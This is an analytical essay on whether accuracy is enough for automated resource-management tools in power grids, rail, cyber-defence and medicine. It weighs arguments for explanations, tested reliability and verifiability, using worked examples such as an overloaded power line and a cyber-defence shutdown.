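# Explanations, trust and decisions in mission-critical automated resource management: is accuracy enough?

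## Automated resource management, its operators and the kinds of explanation they get

Automated resource management is software that forecasts demand or risk and then proposes or carries out an allocation of limited capacity. The capacity may be room on a power line, track for a delayed train, a sector of airspace, a reconnaissance vehicle, a scarce medical treatment or processor time in a data centre. An operation is mission-critical when its failure endangers lives, essential services or the mission itself. In many of these operations, a trained person, the operator, decides what to do with the software's recommendations.

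Engineers, regulators and psychologists disagree about how much operators need to know about the reasons for a recommendation. Part of the disagreement is about evidence, and part arises because "accuracy", "explanation" and "trust" each have several meanings. An argument that is sound for one meaning can fail for another.

Much of this work is still manual. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes engineers who explore remedies largely by hand and test them in a simulator, with little software to suggest what to try. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues) compares power grids, railways and air traffic, with help from the organisations that run them. It found that operators in all three face much the same decision. They have limited time to choose from a very large set of possible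 actions, with uncertain forecasts, limited capacity and conflicting aims.

### From forecast to action

The loop starts with a forecast, whose accuracy is measured by its error. *Sinan* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2021) reports these errors in unusual detail for a system that manages a cloud service's processors. The test service, a social network on 150 cores, is not life-critical, but the loop is the same. One model forecasts how long the slowest requests will take in the next second, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 9.5 milliseconds. Another forecasts whether an allocation will break the service's speed target later on, with 3.1% false positives and 3.9% false negatives. A false positive wastes processors and a false negative leaves users waiting, so the two errors are not equally serious despite their similar rates.

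The next step is optimisation, the search for the best allocation that the forecast permits. The software picks a plan x that minimises a cost C(x) while keeping the flow f(x) on every line at or below that line's limit F. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (Bastianel, Ergun and Roald, 2026) applies this to substation switches, with further limits on voltages and generators. Switching reroutes power cheaply, but it changes flows in nonlinear ways that take a long time to compute, according to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025). Bastianel and colleagues therefore search with a simplified model and then check the result against the full equations.

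Accuracy here can mean how much more the chosen plan costs than the cheapest one that respects every limit, or how many limits the plan breaks. On a standard test grid with 118 nodes, Bastianel and colleagues found that choosing among four prepared switch layouts cut generation costs by at most 0.147%, so a tool that misses the best layout there loses little money. Breaking a limit can be more serious. Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2022), in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero*, trained a switching program in a simulator where a line can exceed its limit for only a few time steps before it disconnects automatically. A severe overload in the simulator disconnects the line at once, and the failure often spreads to other lines.

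The operator then receives a recommendation, which may be one plan or a shortlist. At this stage, accuracy usually means the share of recommendations that are correct by a standard that someone has to specify. Errors in earlier stages also affect later ones. For example, a plan that is optimal for the forecast can be wrong for the hour that follows if the forecast is inaccurate.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes three arrangements for who acts on the software's recommendations. The software may advise while a human implements everything; both may watch, decide and act; or the software may run whole functions by itself while a human directs them and steps in after a fault. In the first arrangement, the human can accept, change or reject the recommendation.

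Operators have limited time to decide. Each action has a "last time to decide", which Mussi and colleagues define as the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. In an example from Marot and colleagues, a forecast at 7:00 shows possible trouble in two areas. In the first, trouble could begin at 9:00, and three remedies would still work after it began. In the second, it could begin at 8:30, and the only remedy has to start within a couple of minutes. An operator who waited for a better forecast would lose the chance to use that remedy.

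Sinan makes a new decision every second, too fast for anyone to approve, so it carries out its own allocations. As a safeguard, it takes processors away more cautiously after missing too many slowdowns.

### An overloaded line, explained seven ways

In a constructed example, a grid company limits the flow on an important line to 500 megawatts (MW), which leaves some reserve below what the line can physically carry. The forecast for the early evening is 550 MW, which is 50 MW over the limit. Plan A changes switches in a substation. It costs nothing and clears the overload, but it pushes power onto a second line, which would then run at 97% of its physical limit. Plan B instead shifts 60 MW of generation from power stations on one side of the line to power stations on the other, at €100 per MW, or €6,000 in total. The tool recommends Plan A.

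Whether the recommendation is correct depends on how heavily a line may be loaded. Dorfer and colleagues treat a grid state as critical once any line exceeds 98% of its limit. By that threshold, Plan A is acceptable and Plan B wastes €6,000. A company that allows only 95% would consider the same recommendation an error.

The tool could show its *weights*. Suppose it scores each plan from 0 (better) to 1 (worse) on cost and on risk, and weights cost at 70% and risk at 30%. Plan A scores 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and Plan B scores 0.7, so the tool picks Plan A, as it would with any weight on risk below 50%. An operator who sees the weights learns how the tool trades off cost against risk and can object to it. However, the weights don't help the operator judge whether the 97% is right.

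The operator needs the *predicted loadings* for that. Under Plan A, the second line runs at 97%. Under Plan B, the first line runs exactly at its ceiling, with the reserve intact, and the second line has spare capacity. An operator can check these numbers in a simulator or against what they remember of similar evenings.

A *counterfactual* gives the result under a changed assumption. If the flow on the second line turned out 4% higher than forecast, its load would be 97% × 1.04, or 100.9%, and Plan A would have replaced one overload with another. Anyone with a grid simulator can produce this counterfactual about the grid. A counterfactual about the tool describes how its recommendation would change, and the operator needs access to the tool to produce one. For example, if the tool applies the 98% threshold, its recommendation changes from A to B once the forecast flow on the second line rises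 by slightly more than 1%.

A *shadow price* is the amount by which the lowest achievable cost falls when one limit is loosened by one unit. Plan B has to shift 60 MW of generation to take 50 MW off the first line, because only part of the shifted generation used to flow over that line. Each MW of relief therefore takes 60/50 = 1.2 MW of shifting, so raising the line's limit by 1 MW would save 1.2 MW of shifting, or €120. This figure is useful to an operator who can request a temporarily higher limit, or to a planner deciding whether to reinforce the line. It holds only under Plan B and for small changes. Under Plan A, the first line is already below its limit, so raising the limit would save nothing.

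A *confidence figure* is much shorter, such as "Plan A, 90%". If the figure is well calibrated, nine in ten recommendations with that label are correct. Participants in the vehicle-assignment experiment of *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) learned that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. An operator can use the figure to decide how carefully to check a recommendation, but not which parts of it to check.

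A *readable rule* might be to use a switching plan if it clears the overload and keeps every other line at or below 98%, and otherwise to buy the cheapest shift of generation. An operator could apply that by hand. Bastianel and colleagues think approximate rules may be possible for real switching decisions once the list of candidate layouts is short, for example by training a simple model on combinations of demand and renewable output, but they have not done this.

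Instead of recommending a single plan, the tool can also give *evidence for and against several options*. Plan A is free and quick but leaves a thin margin on the second line. Plan B keeps the reserve and can be adjusted gradually, but it costs €6,000, and starting up a power station can take hours. GridOptions, a tool in a control room of the grid company TenneT, presents several plans in this way and shows the trade-offs between security and complexity.

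### Systems a person can read, and explanations made afterwards

An operator may see the same readable rule on the screen whether the tool runs on that rule or on a neural network. If it runs on the rule, the system is interpretable, because a person can read and follow the actual decision procedure. If it runs on a neural network and a separate method later produces the rule as a summary, the rule is a post-hoc explanation, and its faithfulness, meaning how well it matches what actually determined the output, is an open question.

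Early expert systems were readable. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes MYCIN, a medical program whose explanations were essentially a trace of the rules it had applied. These traces helped people understand the system, but they tended to be long and poorly suited to what a listener wanted to know. More recent performance gains came largely from black-box methods, which people find hard to inspect.

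Zhang and colleagues applied LIME, a post-hoc method, to moments when their service slowed down although few people were using it. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one input, records the network's output for each and fits a simple linear model to the results. The inputs that matter most in the simple model become the explanation. The explanation highlighted the memory use of one database rather than the components with the heaviest processor load. The researchers found that the database was copying its memory to disk every minute and not handling requests while it did so. Turning off the copying removed most of the slowdowns.

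This is decent evidence that the explanation had picked up something real. But the engineers who received it had time to investigate, unlike the operator with two minutes left to decide. The National Academies committee distinguishes *display transparency*, a real-time view of what the system is doing, from *explainability*, the ability to give the reasons for an output afterwards. The committee thinks operators under time pressure will decide mainly from the display, while explanations will mostly improve their understanding for next time. When there is time to read an explanation before acting, it can affect the decision itself.

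### Aims, reasoning and predicted outcomes

Most experiments on operators' displays take their terms from a US Army Research Laboratory report, *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), which sorts what a display can show into three levels. Level 1 covers the system's current state, aims and proposed action, which in the example means clearing the overload cheaply by Plan A. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it took into account, such as the weights and the 98% threshold. Level 3 covers predicted outcomes, with their likelihood and uncertainty, such as the 97% on the second line and how far off that figure might be.

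An explanation can skip a level. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome (levels 1 and 3), not the reasoning (level 2). Researchers also differ on what the levels include. Chen and colleagues put uncertainty in level 3, while *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* treats a confidence figure as separate from transparency because it gives the odds of an error without showing how the system works.

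Level 2 is useful when the operator has information that the software lacks. In an example from *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a planning system shows that it has respected three constraints, and the operator, who has read intelligence reports, tells it to ignore the third. On the grid, the tool might reject a better plan because its data list a line as out for maintenance, although the operator knows that the crew finished early. The operator can catch this error only if the tool lists the constraints it applied.

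Chen and colleagues state that they do not expect trust to rise with transparency. If a display reveals that the system is unreliable, trust should fall.

### Trust, reliance and two rates

That position makes sense only if trusting the system is different from using it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. Reliance is behaviour, which here means following a recommendation or declining to. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it, because workload and self-confidence also affect what the operator does. An operator may trust the tool and still choose Plan B because nobody is free to supervise the switching, or distrust it and accept Plan A because three other alarms are sounding.

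Researchers call it misuse when people follow automation that is wrong, and disuse when they reject automation that is right. Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of misuse. Its crew relied on a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of disuse, they describe paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers.

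Two rates distinguish these failures. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts. The correct rejection rate, CR, is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. An operator who accepts 72 of the 80 and rejects 8 of the 20 has an H of 90% and a CR of 40%. The overall acceptance rate of 84% does not show that 12 of the accepted recommendations were wrong. An operator who accepts everything has an H of 100% and a CR of zero. Reliance is appropriate when both rates are high, and a trust questionnaire does not measure either of them.

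An operator in a control room can override a bad recommendation and replace it with another bad plan. Chen and colleagues classify this outcome separately, as "error". An operator who turned down Plan A and then shifted too little generation would be an example. This outcome can't occur in an experiment with two options, where rejecting the wrong plan means choosing the right one.

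## The case that operators need explanations as much as accuracy

People who say that accuracy isn't enough may be making a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that an operation can still go badly when most of the software's recommendations are correct. The strong claim is that interpretability is as vital as accuracy. "Interpretability" here loosely covers both readable systems and post-hoc explanations.

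The weak claim, that accuracy is not enough, is easy to establish but implies very little. For example, a correct recommendation is useless if it arrives too late to act on, but an explanation would not fix that. Mussi and colleagues make the weak claim about power grids, railways and air traffic when they write that AI "must go beyond accuracy and performance". The other properties they want include safety, robustness and fairness as well as explainability. The Smith Institute, which has built forecasting models for Britain's electricity system operator, also writes in *Trustworthy AI series, part two* that accuracy scores "are not enough on their own". It wants operators to see both how a recommendation was produced and how uncertain it is.

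Some papers go further. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) calls explainability a prerequisite for adoption, on the grounds that operators disable systems they don't trust and a disabled system provides no benefit. *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (2025), on allocating limited resources, prioritizes interpretability even where it reduces performance somewhat.

The strong claim requires evidence that operators lack explanations in particular, rather than faster answers, confidence figures or better tests, and that lacking them does about as much damage as inaccuracy. Suppose each decision has only two options, and an opaque tool gets 900 of 1,000 recommendations right. If the operator accepts 90% of the correct recommendations and rejects 30% of the wrong ones, that gives 810 + 30 = 840 good decisions. Suppose a tool with explanations gets only 850 right.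 If the operator still accepts 90% of the correct recommendations, that gives 765 good decisions, so the operator must reject 75 of the 150 wrong ones to match the opaque tool's total. The explanations would therefore have to raise the rejection rate for wrong recommendations from 30% to 50% to make up for five points of accuracy. Whether they can do that is an empirical question that the weak claim does not help answer.

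Comparing the need for explanations with the need for accuracy also requires a measure of interpretability, but *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) points out that the term has no agreed meaning. In practice, the claim that operators need explanations as much as accuracy has to be about a particular explanation for a particular operator.

The operational argument for explanations assumes that the objective engineers coded omits things that matter, that operators know facts the software lacks, and that the test data left out rare conditions. Giving the reason for a recommendation exposes such gaps, which the recommendation alone would hide. The argument also assumes that operators ignore advice they cannot understand. Any of these premises could be false even if the others are true.

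### What the objective leaves out

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace the need for explanations to incomplete problem statements. Their medical example is a system that optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty, which engineers can quantify. For the overloaded power line, a forecast that might be 4% too low is uncertain, and an error range can account for that. If the second line also supplies a hospital that the tool does not represent, the problem statement is incomplete, and an error range cannot account for the omission.

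They also say that people don't need an explanation when errors have no serious consequences, or when a system has been studied and validated enough in real use, such as aircraft collision avoidance. Collision avoidance is very high-stakes, so on their account high stakes alone do not create a need for explanations.

Kott, Galaitsi and colleagues (2020), in *Cybertrust*, describe an incomplete objective in cyber-defence. After an attack, a tool recommends disabling an application on the compromised computer, which may stop the threat but also endanger a mission. Suppose the application plans routes for a convoy that leaves in an hour. The tool assessed the attack correctly but had no information about the convoy.

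Engineers could repair the objective instead of explaining it, as cyber-defence researchers have tried to do with mission-dependency models. These models link a mission's objectives to tasks, the tasks to system functions and the functions to particular computers. A tool with an up-to-date model could avoid the bad shutdown without explaining anything. However, *Approaches to Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2018), a NATO workshop report, describes the manual methods for building these models as expensive and unrepeatable. Automation helps somewhat. *Approaches to Modeling the Impact of Cyber Attacks on a Mission* (2017) presents a prototype that finds dependencies automatically, but also mentions researchers who evaluated several such tools, found them inadequate and built their models by hand with experts.

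A log of overrides would help to settle this. Whenever an operator rejects a recommendation because the system left out an aim, the log would record whether the same aim had been left out before. If a few missing aims account for most of these overrides, engineers can add them to the system. If most are new, someone will have to keep catching them as each decision is made.

### What operators know

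Mussi and colleagues expect train dispatchers to check proposed reschedulings against information that the software doesn't have. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument based on high stakes, mainly about courts and hospitals. A central premise is again that a high-stakes decision often depends on facts outside the database, so a person has to combine them with the software's score. If the score comes from a black box, the person can't tell how far to adjust it.

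Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to consider separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, and a readable model would make the omission visible to them. Such models take more work to build, but Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions the extra work is worth doing to avoid a flawed model.

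Rudin's proposed rule is milder than the strong claim. It would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions only where an interpretable model performs equally well. That makes interpretability a tie-breaker, although Rudin thinks such ties are common.

The premise can fail if operators' knowledge adds nothing useful to the software's output. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues for testing whether human judgement improves the best algorithm feasible in a given setting, not whether people outperform the algorithm on average. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) offers a statistical test of whether experts' decisions contain information that an algorithm lacks. When applied to emergency physicians' decisions about whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, the test gave strong evidence that the physicians were using information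 that a common risk score did not capture. Grid and rail companies could run the same kind of test on their own records.

Operators may also have useful information but use it badly. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022), Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues asked 664 people to predict house prices with the help of a model that lacked data on some features of the houses. Prompts about those features made participants more likely to combine the model's prediction with their own judgement, but did not make them more accurate. Less experienced participants did worse if they learned what data the model lacked only during training, though reminders during the task reduced the harm. In every condition, people with the model predicted better than the model alone.

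*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* offers an explanation for this kind of trouble, finding that people tend to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using the same weight every time. For example, someone who expects to sell 140 units when the algorithm forecasts 100 might enter 120 whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. They should move closer to 140 if they know about a promotion that the algorithm has no data on, and probably stay at 100 if they know nothing extra. In an online experiment on product demand, this habit raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. Telling people which inputs the algorithm used cut the error by 25%, even when the algorithm was a black box. Teaching them to depart from the forecast only on the basis of their private information cut it by 34%.

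These results support the premise but make the strong claim harder to defend, because participants improved when they were given only a list of the algorithm's inputs, without learning how the algorithm produced its output. Justifying a full explanation would require showing that operators who get one do better than operators who get only the list. That comparison should use trained operators, since tasks involving house prices and product demand are very different from control-room work.

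### Conditions that the tests missed

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system may fail. Conditions also change after testing. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, co-written by the cybersecurity agencies CISA (US) and the Australian Signals Directorate, warns that models used in essential services may drift over time.

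Rudin describes how, during the 2018 California wildfires, Google was using a proprietary air-quality model from BreezoMeter that rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities, while other models showed it was dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin argues that outsiders will never learn what went wrong because the model is secret. This is a good argument for letting engineers inspect a model after a failure, but a weaker one for explaining each forecast to an operator, since the evidence against this one came from the other models and the ash.

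Safeguards other than explanations may be enough in rare conditions. Marot and colleagues proposed a grid agent that, as Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe it, sends the operator an alarm in advance when its confidence in its own action is low. An alarm takes less time to read than an explanation. But a model can have high confidence in a wrong action under conditions it has never encountered, and the agent would then send no alarm. An explanation might help in that case if it showed, for example, that the model was relying on a sensor blocked by smoke. But it could also make a bad forecast seem plausible.

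Grid companies could compare explanations with alarms in a simulator, using past emergencies kept out of the software's training data. Some operators would get explanations, some alarms and some neither. The companies would measure how long each group took to decide and how many bad recommendations it rejected.

### Whether a reason exposes the gap

The argument depends most on this premise, because the gaps described so far support the strong claim only if explanations reveal them. Sometimes they do. Rudin cites a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which described the type of X-ray machine and not the patient's anatomy. An explanation that highlighted the word would alert any radiologist to the problem.

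Omissions are harder to see because an explanation usually lists what the system used. A reader can spot an omission only if the list is complete and they know what else belongs on it. Rudin compares COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors, with a three-rule model that uses only age, sex and the number of past offences. Anyone can see that the three-rule model leaves out the seriousness of the crime. A post-hoc summary of the five most influential factors in COMPAS would not show whether seriousness was missing or ranked below the top five.

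Short models also reduce the chance of typing errors, although this is a reason to use short models rather than to explain long ones. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, independently of each other, the chance of at least one error among 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. With three entries it is about 3%.

In the cyber-defence case, suppose the operator is told that the tool flagged the application because of its traffic to an unknown server. This explanation is true and relevant, but it makes the harmful recommendation more convincing. An explanation of how the tool chose its response might list three factors: the severity of the attack, the risk of spread and the time needed for repairs. An operator who knows about the convoy could then see that the mission isn't among them. An operator who doesn't know about the convoy wouldn't learn about it from either explanation.

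A line on the screen showing that the convoy needs this application for the next hour would help both operators. This mission fact wouldn't explain the tool's reasoning, but it would often be enough to make them look for another way to contain the attack. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) studies a related design, in which software picks out important facts of a case to help a person decide. Its theoretical model suggests that this is harder than it looks, because people may also draw conclusions from why the software chose those facts.

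The mission fact leaves open whether the tool has already taken the convoy into account. If it has, and still recommends a shutdown because the attack could disable the whole network, overriding it would be a mistake. To avoid that mistake, the operator needs to know whether mission needs were among the tool's inputs and, ideally, how much weight they had. An explanation is hard to replace here, but it can be short.

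Kott and colleagues think it is a mistake to demand more, because forcing AI to explain itself may limit it to strategies that people already recognise. They would show the operator a confidence level, let the operator vary the inputs and set out the trade-offs in a weighted score, like the one for the two grid plans. An operator could then raise the weight on the mission and see at what point a milder response scores higher, such as cutting the computer off from outside networks while the application keeps running. But a tool that leaves out the mission has no such weight to change, so this remedy also depends on someone noticing the omission.

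There is little direct evidence that operators need explanations as much as accuracy. *COOPA* (2026) describes a system that turns written planning problems into optimisation models and links each part of the model to the sentence it came from. A planner could use the links to check that a capacity limit is right, but the developers did not measure whether the links helped people find more errors. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support* says that operators need explanations to trust AI fully, but that current explanation techniques "tend to be untrustworthy".

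A decisive experiment would give security analysts the same recommendations with the tool's reasons, the mission facts, both or neither. Some of the recommendations would take the mission into account and others would not. If analysts with only the mission facts and a list of inputs did as well as those with full reasons, the strong claim would fail in this case.

### Advice that operators ignore

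The last premise is about how operators use these systems. *OpsAgent* (2025), on a system that diagnoses faults in online services, reports that engineers often needed more than a diagnosis before they would trust it and act, and that the reasoning and collected evidence could help them even when the diagnosis was wrong. Its quantitative support is slight, since three engineers rated reports on 150 incidents, and ratings of clarity do not show whether an engineer would have acted differently without the explanation. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), about an AI companion for security analysts, likewise puts trust in the companion's reasoning first. *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* cites surveys in which clinicians preferred models that supported shared decisions and accountability, even with modest losses in performance, though clinicians may not act on these stated preferences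 at work.

People also come to rely on things they can't explain. Kott and colleagues argue that trust in AI can grow from performance over time, as trust between people does. Mussi and colleagues accept that tactical operators, who make decisions within minutes, may not need to understand the algorithms as long as the system's actions are safe. They also concede that there is little evidence on how transparency affects operators' performance.

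Higher adoption also doesn't guarantee better decisions. If explanations lead operators to accept more recommendations of every kind, they will accept more correct ones and more wrong ones. Whether decisions improve then depends on how often the tool is wrong and how much harm its errors do. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have tested how displays meant to guide trust affect security analysts' decisions, especially when missed attacks and false alarms differ greatly in the harm they cause.

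To test the premise, a company could introduce the same tool with explanations in some control rooms and without them in others, and show both groups its track record. After several months, it would compare both rates and how often operators still consulted the tool. If operators without explanations stopped using an accurate tool, the premise would hold there. If they kept using it and rejected just as many of its errors, the company would need some other reason to pay for explanations.

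## Two opposing views: tested performance is enough, and explanations help only when they can be checked

Critics of the strong claim hold one of two views. The reliability view is that operators may rely on a tool because it has performed well in good tests, and that engineers should put their effort into the tests. The verifiability view is that an explanation helps an operator only if it makes a wrong recommendation easier to detect, which many explanations do not.

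### Relying on what works

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known argument for the reliability view in 2019, using examples from medicine. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) summarise it in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* before replying to it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although nobody is sure why it works. Patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor knows why. Less accurate models put patients at risk, so a blanket preference for simpler ones is "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for the risk.

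In medicine, too, a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. It took a series of clinical trials to show that the theory was wrong.

Juan Durán has turned this attitude into a theory of justified belief called computational reliabilism. Durán and Formanek first set it out for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). They argue that a person is justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it, whether or not they can follow the process. In an example they borrow, a good cup from a reliable espresso machine means the next cup will probably be good too, while a good cup from an unreliable machine was luck and is much weaker evidence about the next one.

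Reliability in this sense is more than accuracy. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network from 2016 that sorted ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal". The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect. Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing its outputs, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances and the network used only facial traits. Besides technical performance, Durán therefore wants evidence that a system fits established knowledge in its field and has survived criticism and replication by others. So even a leading defender of opaque systems accepts the weak claim that accuracy isn't enough. Durán's remedy is more evidence of reliability, which doesn't require the operator to see any of the system's reasoning.

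How far such evidence can replace an explanation depends on which worry the explanation is meant to address. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) reports that Krishnan (2020) distinguishes three worries about clinicians who can't follow a system's reasoning: they may not be justified in accepting its output, they may miss bias in it, and they may have no rational way to settle a disagreement with it. A good performance record directly justifies accepting the output. An audit that compares error rates between patient groups can find many biases without anyone inspecting the model's internals.

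Cases where the tool and an operator disagree are harder. Suppose a control room's log shows that the tool was right in 70 of its last 100 disagreements with operators. That is a reason to defer to it next time. But an operator who knows that a maintenance crew finished early has a reason to think this disagreement is unlike most of the others, and can't tell from the log whether the tool had the same information.

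### Running the tool instead of reading it

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, makes the stronger claim that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while the ability to run a model at will is both. Shen treats trust as the expectation that a model will fulfil a "contract", which specifies tasks, the data on which the model will face them and a standard for success. Anyone who can run the model on those tasks and data can find out whether it meets the standard, even if they can't see inside it. Reading the model is not enough once it is complex, just as software engineers test complicated programs even when they have the full code.

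The first half of this argument follows almost entirely from the definition of trust. In practice, the hard parts are writing the contract and finding the data. In the cyber-defence case, the tool that shut down the convoy's application would have met a contract that covered stopping attacks but not protecting missions. Shen concedes that looking inside a model helps when goals are vague or data are scarce, especially for finding failures. For example, if engineers find that an image classifier recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon next to it, they can predict that it will fail on sauce without a spoon, even if they have no such pictures to test. Vague goals and scarce data are common in emergencies, so this concession applies to many of the cases that worry people about mission-critical tools.

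Running a model at will also takes time and access that engineers have and operators usually lack. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, uses the same division of labour to argue that explanations mainly help the people who design and troubleshoot military systems. Nobody reads an explanation during the mission if a weapon operates without human oversight, and a person overseeing it may have only seconds to do so. A short explanation may leave out the factor that is about to cause a mistake, and the reader may need a computer scientist's training to understand a complete one.

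Wood thinks these users need to be able to predict what the system will do in a given situation, and that they learn this by training with one system for a long time. Wood compares them to combat dog handlers, who can't read a dog's mind but know when it is likely to misbehave. Wood claims to recognise six kinds of sniffing in a pet dog, and doubts that a stranger could do so from a written description. Explanations might do harm by encouraging commanders to think that anybody with general training can oversee any system.

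This argument is persuasive for weapons that act within seconds, but less so for a planner who has twenty minutes to decide which reconnaissance vehicle to send. The analogy with dogs is also limited, because a handler sees the dog every day and learns from its frequent small mistakes, whereas an operator may see how a tool performs in a serious emergency only once a year. A software update can also change a tool's behaviour overnight, and its operators would then have to relearn it.

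### What the record has to cover

If a record of performance is to replace explanations, it should come from conditions like those in which operators will use the tool. Durán points to Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the judgement of local clinicians. The American record was therefore not enough to justify using the system in those countries, although disagreement with local clinicians doesn't prove that the system was wrong.

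The tests should also cover the equipment and people around the software. Durán's example is Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, its operators lacked the training to interpret them, and no backup mechanism limited the damage. An accuracy score for the software alone would not have revealed most of these problems.

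A grid company could approve a tool only for particular conditions, as regulators do with drugs. For example, it could approve the tool for overloads on certain lines, but not during storms or while a substation is under repair. The company would then compare the tool's recommendations with outcomes and withdraw approval if errors became too frequent. The limits matter because an average can hide a complete failure in rare conditions. If 2% of decisions are made in emergencies, a tool that is right in 97% of ordinary cases and wrong in every emergency still has an overall accuracy of 0.98 × 97%, or about 95%.

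Testing the tool separately on emergencies is difficult because there are so few of them. Suppose it has made the right recommendation in all ten storms so far. Even if the storms were independent and alike, its true error rate q could be as high as about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level, found by solving (1 − q)¹⁰ = 0.05. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 storms without an error.

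A drug trial can enrol hundreds or thousands of patients, and human bodies change little between the trial and the prescription. A power grid changes whenever a company connects a wind farm or closes a power station, so a record from three years ago describes a somewhat different grid. In cyber-defence and war, opponents also look for ways to defeat the tool. A simulator can generate 300 storms in an afternoon, but if it shares the tool's mistaken assumptions about how lines fail, the tests will not reveal those mistakes.

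The analogy is weak in another way that favours explanations. Doctors can't calculate what lithium will do to a patient's mood, but engineers can use the physics of power lines to calculate what a switching plan will do to the flows. An operator can therefore have an explanation of a plan's effects even if the tool that chose it is opaque. The analogy fits demand forecasts better, since they depend on human behaviour, which nobody can calculate in this way.

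### The reply about users

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard object that an accurate system doesn't necessarily lead to better health. They share the worry that users will ignore a system they don't understand, and think this gives designers a reason to prefer interpretable systems even if the clinicians' attitude is only a prejudice. Some clinicians also want a system for tasks where accuracy matters less. Hatherley and colleagues cite a pathologist who wanted software only to point out suspicious regions of an image, and didn't need it to be very accurate because the pathologist would examine those regions anyway.

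They also argue that the clinicians may be right. People sometimes reject an algorithm that would have improved their decisions, most often when they are experts, have seen it make a mistake or find it opaque. A less accurate system that clinicians interpret well could therefore do more for patients than a more accurate one that they misuse. Hatherley and colleagues say that always putting accuracy first may be a lethal prejudice too.

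The reply is a sound objection to testing software alone and assuming that better decisions will follow. Supporters of the reliability view can answer it by testing operators and software together. For example, a hospital could compare patients' outcomes under an accurate opaque system and a less accurate readable one, and keep whichever did better. Hatherley and colleagues show that the readable system could lead to better outcomes, but they don't show that it usually does. Their case is mainly for systems that people can read directly, because they think post-hoc explanations add another layer of uncertainty.

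### Explanations that make checking cheaper

The verifiability view concerns an operator who has to accept or reject a single recommendation. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. Its main example is a tool that reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, the person has to solve the maze or trust the tool. If the tool also draws the path, the person can trace it in a few seconds and see whether it goes through a wall.

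The check works in only one direction, because a bad path doesn't prove that there is no good one. It also depends on the question: if the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to the exit the tool chose does little to confirm the answer. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, since the person could compare them. Even then, the person would have to trust that the tool had found the shortest paths.

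Most explanations that researchers have tested are more like a list of the inputs that influenced the output than like the path. Such a list can reassure a person when the tool is wrong for a plausible reason, and the person may reject a correct answer if the tool reached it for a bad reason. Someone who avoids that mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

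It is easy to check in a simulator that Plan A clears the overload on the power line, but much harder to check that no cheaper plan exists, because that means ruling out every alternative.

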